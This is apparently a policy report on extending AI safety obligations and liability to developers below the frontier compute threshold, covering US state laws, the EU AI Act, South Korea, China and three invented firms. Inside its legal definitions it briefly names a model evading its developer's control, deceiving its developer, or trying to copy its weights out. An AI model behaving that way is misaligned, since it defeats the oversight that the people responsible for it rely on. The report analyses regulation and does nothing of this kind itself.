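# Extending safety obligations and liability to AI developers below frontier scale

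## Which firms are below the frontier, and how law can reach them

The strictest parts of AI safety law apply to only a few companies. Most US AI safety laws and bills identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A company that has trained a model above this threshold is a frontier developer. A below-frontier firm is any other company that builds capable AI models or products, including start-ups with a few dozen staff and companies that train large models of their own.

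Most below-frontier firms buy, download or modify a model that someone else trained. A legislator who wants to place a duty on them therefore has to know who did which part of the work.

### How firms build and sell a model

A developer trains a foundation model on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. (The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model".) Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it is good at predicting what comes next. The usual score for this stage is the loss, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens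 the behavior that scored well. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant.

The second stage can add a great deal of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data to report that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The numbers are rough, because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Still, these models evidently gained a good share of their capability after pretraining.

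Pretraining keeps the number of builders small because few companies can own or rent enough hardware for it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000 specialised chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 in all at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve its users. According to leaked figures in the same article, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days.

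Changing a model after its original training costs far less. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, often to bring out a particular skill. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) draws on earlier technical work to estimate its typical cost at below 1% of the original training cost. A firm can also leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a search engine, or write scaffolding, which is ordinary software that breaks a job into steps, passes results from one copy of the model to another and feeds the outcome back in. With enough tools and scaffolding, a model that answers questions becomes an agent, which carries out long tasks with little or no human help.

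How much a firm can change a model depends on how the firm gets it. With paid access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the customer's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), so the developer can watch the traffic, change the terms or close the account. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune models on the developer's own machines. With an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights, run the model privately and alter it, and the developer cannot recall copies already made. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open-weight models, and Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as examples of closed ones.

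A firm that downloads a model's weights can change the model more deeply than one that fine-tunes it through an API, and the original developer can see little of what it changes. But Williams and colleagues point out that the firm with the weights may also be better placed to find and fix the problems it causes, because a firm using an API cannot look inside the model.

The company that trained the general model is the upstream developer, and a company that fine-tunes, extends or otherwise modifies it is a downstream developer. Chip makers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services supply the computing power, and data providers such as Scale AI supply training data. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face store models for others to download, and app stores distribute finished products. The users may be companies or individuals. One company may have several of these roles. For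 example, OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and has run a store for products that other people build on them.

There are many downstream developers. Williams and colleagues count over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of existing ones. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Both counts are now out of date and surely too low. It is also unclear who belongs in the category. Williams and colleagues exclude anyone who uses a model unmodified, yet their list of modifications includes prompting, which only changes the text given to the model. Read literally, their definition covers any business that writes careful instructions for a chatbot. They deliberately chose a broad definition and expect legislators to narrow it.

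### Why the law began with the largest developers

Legislators who worried about severe harms, such as AI help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, had decent reasons to start with the companies that train the biggest models. These companies were few enough that a small public office could hope to know them all. They had money and staff, and several had already written risk-management policies. Their models were also the most capable, and legislators have generally treated capability as a stand-in for risk. Williams and colleagues want attention to spread further down the chain, but they still call the upstream starting point sensible.

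Laws in other fields have long scaled duties to the size of a business. Bommasani and colleagues collect US examples in a report that California's governor requested. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties, and workplace-safety rules partly exempt employers of ten or fewer people from keeping injury logs. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. The reasoning is that a burden should match both the risk a firm creates and its means to comply. Some compliance work is the same whatever a firm's size, so it burdens small firms most. For example, three full-time safety staff are 5% of a company of 60 but only 0.06% of a company of 5,000.

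How to treat developers below the compute threshold has become a more pressing question. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If they did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. A new developer that matched Anthropic's other models with the same amount of compute would fall outside the definition.

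Firms that trail the leaders can also catch up more easily by learning from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not benefit from the leaders' work. One channel is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Others include copying efficiency gains that a leader has already proved, buying the same specialised training data at a lower price, and gossip among researchers. The estimate concerns large Chinese laboratories, so it is weaker evidence about a start-up with 60 staff, though most of these channels are open to any competent firm.

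A downstream firm that modifies a model can also remove safeguards that the law required the upstream developer to build in.

The objections to going further are mostly about how many firms the law would cover and the cost. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which Sacks attributed to Anthropic, for setting its threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Sacks's "eventually" is fair, because training runs tend to grow and a fixed threshold will cover more firms each year unless it is raised. Williams and colleagues share part of the concern. They think directly regulating downstream developers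 could be impractical and stifle innovation, and they would reserve it for firms that can raise risk to an unacceptable level.

### Three invented firms

"Below-frontier" covers businesses with little in common, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another. Three invented companies show the range.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Its own general model | Autonomous security-testing agent | Agent for hospitals and banks |
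| Source of the model | Trains it, with 4 × 10^25 operations | Downloads open weights and fine-tunes them | Pays another company for access |
| Size | $80 million in revenue | 60 staff, $15 million in revenue | $40 million in revenue |
| Control over the weights | Full | Full over its own copy | None |

Firm A is an upstream developer in every respect except scale. It would need two and a half times as much training compute to reach the US threshold of 10^26, though it already exceeds the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and in the draft that Sacks criticised. Scaled down in proportion, You's estimate implies that Firm A's training run would occupy at least 8,000 chips, a big project for a company with $80 million in revenue, though small by the leaders' standards. Firm A chose the training data, ran the training and can test the model at any point, and there is no other company upstream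 to catch what it misses.

Firm B sells an agent that breaks into a client's computer systems, with the client's permission, and reports the weaknesses it finds. The same skill could be used to attack systems without permission. Firm B spent little on training, perhaps a tiny fraction of what the upstream developer spent, so a compute threshold is unlikely to cover it. The upstream developer, which released the model's weights, has no contract that lets it supervise Firm B's work and may not know that Firm B exists.

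Firm C has the least control over its model and the most sensitive customers. It writes the scaffolding, connects the agent to patient files or payment systems, and decides what the agent may do without asking a person. But it cannot retrain the model when the model goes wrong, and the upstream developer can change or withdraw the model. The developer can also see Firm C's requests, though it knows little about hospitals or banks.

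None of the three firms is small by the standards of the older size exemptions. Firm B, the smallest, has six times the staff at which a firm loses its partial exemption from keeping injury logs, and thirty times the revenue at which federal record-keeping duties begin. Many of the firms below the compute threshold are ordinary mid-sized businesses, and such businesses are used to regulation in other fields.

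### Duties before harm, payment after it

Law can act on firms like these before or after harm occurs. A mandate is a duty that applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Suppose a statute requires Firm B to test, before each release, whether its agent stays inside the network it has permission to attack, and to file the results with a public office. If Firm B skips the test, the office can fine it even if the agent never left that network. A direct mandate is one that falls on the AI firm itself and that a public authority can enforce against that firm.

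Liability applies after harm occurs. Suppose Firm B's agent does stray and wipes the records of a company that never hired the firm. That company can sue for its losses, and in an ordinary negligence case it has to show that Firm B owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. No official needs to foresee the accident, write a rule about it or inspect anyone. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make the firm careful beforehand, but this works only if the firm expects injured people to trace the harm to it and has the money to pay them. A firm too poor to pay what a court could award is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it only weakly.

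Williams and colleagues consider liability as a possible alternative to new mandates on downstream firms that modify models. Lawmakers could simply clarify how existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) applies to these firms. This would keep regulation narrow, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it would be enough on its own.

### Duties to the state and duties under a contract

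The effect of a duty also depends on whom the firm owes it to. Suppose a hospital's contract requires Firm C to report any serious malfunction of its agent within a day. If Firm C doesn't report one, the hospital can claim damages or end the contract. Usually nobody else can act on the breach, and the hospital can overlook it or negotiate the clause away at renewal. Under a direct mandate, Firm C would owe the same report to the public authority, so the hospital could not waive it.

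The two can be combined. In a flow-down, a sector regulator (an agency that supervises one industry) may order hospitals or banks to put certain terms into their contracts with suppliers, who must pass the terms on to their own suppliers. The pressure starts with the state, but Firm C is still bound by a promise to its customer, which it could escape by selling to somebody else. A flow-down would reach Firm B only if Firm B had customers under such an order.

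### Statutory authority

A US agency has only the powers that a legislature has given it by statute, over the persons and for the purposes that the statute names, so it cannot impose a duty merely because the duty would be useful. Lawyers call these powers its statutory authority. The standard example is the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco. In 1996 the agency, whose statute covered drugs and medical devices, issued rules to keep cigarettes away from minors, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, though the justices did not doubt that smoking was a grave threat to public health. The agency got that power in 2009, when Congress passed a new statute.

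The same test applies to AI firms. A banking agency may give orders to Firm C, and not just to the bank that buys from it, only if the agency's statute covers banks' suppliers. An agency with power to protect patients' privacy could probably not use it to make Firm B measure how well its agent attacks computer networks, because that is a different purpose.

Agencies may nevertheless have more power than they use. Bommasani and colleagues argue that addressing harm from AI does not necessarily require powers written for AI, and that reviewing existing powers also shows where there are real gaps. California Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered such a review in 2023, when Executive Order N-12-23 told state agencies to evaluate their regulatory and enforcement authority under existing law. State legislatures, by contrast, need no grant of power from Congress to regulate a company like Firm A, but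 federal law can displace the laws they pass, which is known as preemption.

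## What present law requires of these firms

No US federal statute sets safety duties for AI developers as a class. The closest equivalent is a June 2026 executive order that, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. The binding rules come from the states and from abroad. Some address catastrophic risk and mostly apply to developers above a certain size. Others address particular uses of AI and cover small firms too, but mostly for lesser harms.

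### The three state frontier laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois later copied most of it. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts towards the 10^26 threshold both the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

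Firm A's model is below the threshold. But the statute also covers intended compute, so Firm A would become a frontier developer on the day it began a run meant to exceed the threshold. If a company with $2 billion in revenue owned Firm A by then, Firm A would immediately be in the heavier tier.

California's law does not cover Firm B, even if the model it downloaded took more than 10^26 operations to train, because the law counts only the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use". New York's law has the same wording. The Illinois definition omits that clause and refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". An Illinois official could try to argue that a firm fine-tuning a frontier open-weight model is itself training a frontier model. The argument looks weak, since the rest of the act follows California's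 closely.

Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new model, including facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or silence or punish the employees who manage that risk for reporting a serious danger.

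These terms are narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident generally involves death, bodily injury or harm on that scale, though it also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 would normally not require Firm B to report that its agent had strayed and wiped one company's records, even if Firm B were a frontier developer.

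Most of the duties fall on large developers. The law requires them to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they apply safeguards, how they protect unreleased weights and how they handle incidents. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

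Only large frontier developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A company with $80 million in revenue that crossed the compute threshold would have to report incidents, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so, although its employees could still sue over retaliation. Summaries of the law can blur this distinction between developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the risk-assessment summaries among the duties of all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only of large ones. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 and changing nothing else would therefore require very little of Firm A. It would have to publish a page of product facts and report serious incidents, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do either.

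New York and Illinois keep the same two tiers and the same thresholds. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
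| Registration with the state (large developers) | No | Every two years, plus a share of the running costs | Every year, plus a share of the running costs |
| Independent audit (large developers) | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law was originally stronger. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute, prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and carried penalties of up to $30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition of changes, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier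 AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the bill put broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definitions.

It also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including extra reporting requirements. The office probably could not use this power to cover smaller firms, because it may only implement an article whose duties fall on frontier developers, and a rule aimed at Firm A would exceed its statutory authority.

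Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its main novelty is the annual outside audit it requires of large developers from 2028. The developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor must see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. CSIS notes that drafts of the California and New York laws contained a similar duty, which legislators dropped from the final versions. Registration and whistleblower protection start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which argues that the three laws now amount to a de facto national standard. All three exempt firms below the threshold,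 and a federal law could still preempt the state laws.

California's legislators deliberately left smaller firms out of SB 53, and its findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also found that models from such companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 53 gives little help in drafting that legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the statute directs it to keep them aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced companies, and only the legislature can adopt a change. The statute also encourages voluntary reports about less powerful models, but only from frontier developers.

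### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under European Commission guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the US threshold. The provider must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

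The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, a power that CSIS counts among the main differences from US law. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties do not depend on revenue, so they apply to Firm A in full if it offers its model in Europe.

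A company can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the Code's terms alongside those of SB 53. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. They must bring in independent external evaluators for a new model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, and the Code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days of access. They must also protect weights against outside criminals and insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

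This is a serious burden for Firm A, which has $80 million in revenue. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the firm would risk about a fifth of a year's revenue. American rivals of the same size would face nothing comparable at home.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change those dates but postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as judging whether a person should get a loan. Those duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical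 devices that already need safety approval.

The delay matters most to Firm C, which trains no model but may well sell a high-risk system. Firm B gets the lightest treatment, because a firm that alters another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the alteration is very large, and an agent that tests computer networks is not normally on the high-risk list.

### South Korea and China

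South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties are to identify, assess and reduce risks over a model's life and to have a system for handling accidents. They apply only to models that used at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria in the government's decree, so Firm A is exempt for much the same reason as in California. The rest of the act has no compute threshold. Firms that offer generative AI must tell users so and label the output. Firms whose AI makes important decisions in fields such as health care, lending, energy or hiring must also keep a risk-management plan, explain results where technically possible, provide human supervision and keep records. Firm C would have duties under this act but little financial reason to perform them, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised at least a year's grace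 before imposing any fines.

Unlike all of these, China bases its obligations on public release rather than size. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public in mainland China a service able to shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots, however small the model. A product that only calls an already approved model can usually go through a lighter registration. The measures do not apply to internal tools or others not open to the public, so they would not cover Firm B if it sold only to businesses.

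The system shows that a state can process many developers without using a compute threshold. By the end of 2024, the national regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing and local offices had registered another 105. But the assessment mostly covers the model's output, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, and it lists political content first among the risks to check.

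### Laws that depend on the use

State laws on particular uses cover many more American firms than the frontier laws do, and the companion chatbot rules are the most demanding of them. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, apart from certain educational and workplace products. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, all operators must establish users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Those that admit children must assess the risks before release, document how they reduce them, and follow a written protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm. By default, a child may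 use the product for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

Operators must also undergo independent child safety audits and repeat the risk assessment every year, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. A start-up with five staff and a companion app therefore has to pay for an outside audit in California, while the state requires none from the companies that build the most powerful models. Legislators evidently will put a heavy duty on a small firm when its type of product is easy to identify and has already harmed children. This is the best precedent in current US law for extending duties below the frontier, but it is only a partial one, because people drafting a rule on cyberattacks or weapons would have far fewer past injuries to point to.

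California has also extended its AI Transparency Act by deleting the size threshold, which had limited the Act to generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed the threshold on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once (National Law Review, *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws*, 2026). Any provider whose system is publicly accessible in the state must now put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio the system generates, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool for checking them. This was easy partly because a small firm can add a mark to a file much as a large one does. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes scarce specialists, so deleting the size threshold in SB 53 would cost small firms much more.

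Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about their training data since January 2026 (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). It also covers firms that substantially modify a model made available to Californians. It exempts tools whose only purpose is security, so Firm B may not be covered.

Other state laws deal with decisions about individuals. Colorado passed a broad act in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must give documentation to the businesses that use these tools, and those businesses must notify the people affected and offer an explanation and human review after an adverse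 decision. California's SB 947 forbids employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. This rule applies to employers, so it may affect the firms that build the software only through their customers.

Texas's law, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers and deployers of any size. It bans building or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce certain sexual material, such as images of child abuse. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and only after giving the firm 60 days to fix the violation. Firm B would not violate the law by releasing its agent without testing unless it intended a banned use, such as helping criminals.

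### Firms A, B and C under each law

The table assumes that each firm sells its product in every place listed. It leaves out general law, such as negligence and criminal hacking law, and the rules that apply to Firm C's customers because they are hospitals and banks.

| Law | Firm A: own model, 4 × 10^25 operations | Firm B: fine-tuned security agent | Firm C: agent for hospitals and banks |
|---|---|---|---|
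| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Nothing: below 10^26 | Nothing: another company did the main training | Nothing: trains no model |
| EU AI Act | Full duties for a model presumed to pose systemic risk | Nothing as a model provider | High-risk system duties from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notices and labels | Notices and labels | Notices and labels, plus risk management and human supervision for care or lending decisions |
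| China's generative AI measures | Filing and security assessment if the public can use it | Nothing if it sells only to businesses | Nothing for staff tools; filing or registration if the public uses it |
| California companion chatbot law | Only if it offers a companion product | Nothing | Nothing |
| California content and training-data laws | Hidden marks on images, video and audio; training-data summary | Possibly exempt as a security tool | Probably nothing, as its agent is not open to the public |
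| Colorado, from 2027 | Probably nothing unless it markets the model for covered decisions | Nothing | Documentation, if the agent influences care or lending decisions |
| Texas | Ban on intentional abuse | Ban on intentional abuse | Ban on intentional abuse |
| **Duties that no US law in this table imposes** | Testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting the weights, reporting incidents | Testing that the agent stays inside the permitted network, vetting customers, protecting the altered weights, reporting an attack on a stranger | Testing the agent before release, limiting what it does without approval, reporting malfunctions to a public authority |

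## Deciding which firms a rule covers

To extend safety duties to firms such as A and B, a legislature must write a definition that lets each firm determine whether it is covered. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed seven main tests: training compute, revenue, spending on AI development, a model's measured capability, how far a firm has modified another company's model, the sector in which customers use the product, and the number of users.

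### Criteria for a threshold

SB 53 lists criteria for comparing such tests. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the law will cover them, how complicated that judgment is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. The department must also hear from academics, industry and open-source developers, and follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

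The practical criteria closely match those of Bommasani and colleagues, who explain that a company cannot go back and change how it selected its training data if it learns only after release that a rule covers it. They also warn against letting companies decide whether a rule covers them. New York did this with an earlier AI rule, and the result was widespread "null compliance," in which most companies did nothing and outsiders could not tell which of them were breaking the rule.

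A definition can meet all of these criteria and still miss a dangerous firm. For a rule that reaches below the frontier, it also matters how easily a firm can avoid falling under the definition and how many harmless small firms it covers.

The department must send the legislature its first report by 1 January 2027. It collected comments through an online form until the end of May 2026. The state's register of agency reports, California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August, and the department appears to have published nothing by early December. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do, in addition to compute or revenue. But it must keep the definitions focused on the frontier, so it is unlikely to recommend covering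 Firm B.

### Training compute

Compute became the standard test partly because a developer has to secure thousands of chips before a large training run, so it knows well in advance whether the run will pass the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could find the companies building the largest models by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run.

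That prediction has become much less reliable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern by using less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer. The strongest evidence is Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, because it rests on a developer's own records. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

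SB 53 partly makes up for this, since a single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and the definition sets no end date for that status. However, most of the law's duties apply only to the company's frontier models. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not be one, even if it were the best model Anthropic sold.

Outsiders also struggle to check which companies are over the threshold. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). CSIS concluded from this that SB 53's main duties would in practice reach only those two companies. The list may well be incomplete, since SB 53 does not require companies to publish their compute, and Anthropic may belong on it. Around fifteen more models fell between 10^25 and 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 would have covered about eighteen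 models.

As algorithms improve, capable models will keep falling below any fixed compute threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Firm A, which trains with 4 × 10^25 operations, could reach it in about six months. After about 15 months, developers could train a model with that capability below the EU's threshold of 10^25. These dates assume that the pace holds and that Firm A learns new methods as soon as anyone does. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so a small firm will probably take longer.

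Whether a compute threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If legislators want to keep catching models with a fixed dangerous ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a weapon, the threshold has to fall about sixfold a year. If they want to supervise the few most advanced companies, it has to rise as those companies' training runs grow, so one threshold can't serve both purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the second kind of law. They expect the most powerful models to outgrow today's thresholds within a few years, and warn that a fixed threshold will then cover more and more firms that are nowhere near the frontier.

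Training compute is also getting harder to calculate. Pretraining once used about 99% of a model's training compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute that generated synthetic training data, whether it should count part of a run twice if the run fails and restarts, and whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training. States that answer these questions differently could classify the same model differently.

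Some developers may try to stay below the threshold on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine ways to do this without giving up much capability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists four:

- The developer fine-tunes a smaller model that already exists instead of training a new one.
- It reuses components of existing models, so that much of the compute behind the new model belongs to earlier projects.
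- It expands a model, which means enlarging one that is already trained and continuing from there instead of starting a big one from nothing.
- It spends more compute when the model answers, for example by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

SB 53 partly closes the first three routes because a developer must include later changes in its count, so it cannot split one large run into two smaller ones. A firm that starts from another company's model, as Firm B does, can still use these routes.

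No threshold now in force counts the compute a model uses to answer. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers once might need only 10^24 if it makes many attempts. The developer then pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model. That would be expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but it may be affordable for Firm B, whose clients pay for a thorough attack on their systems.

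Pistillo and Villalobos still defend compute thresholds because they let a regulator identify potentially dangerous models early and easily. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that compute should not be the only test and works best as a simple first filter for finding firms that deserve a closer look.

### Revenue and development spending

Revenue is easier to check than compute. A company knows last year's figure when the year begins, and a regulator can compare it with tax returns and audited accounts. SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a company cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its sales into a subsidiary.

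However, revenue has little to do with danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product on sale has almost no revenue, so under SB 53 it would avoid the heavier duties and all the fines, however large its models were. Headcount has the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by such measures, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI looks large. They cite DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer whose models became very influential.

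Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies based on their annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute. This is an entity-based approach, meaning that the law covers a company because of what the company is. US regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, because financial products change too fast for a law to list the risky ones. The approach would cover a large developer's small models as well as its biggest. It would also cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as theft of secret training methods or sabotage by an insider.

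The argument for a spending threshold is persuasive for the largest companies. Such a threshold would solve much of the problem shown in Kaplan's data, since a company that spends billions on AI would stay covered even if each of its models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company would usually know from its budget whether it would cross the threshold. Companies could try to stay below it by relabelling research as ordinary engineering or paying a partner to do the work, so the statute would need to define AI development carefully and count affiliates' spending together.

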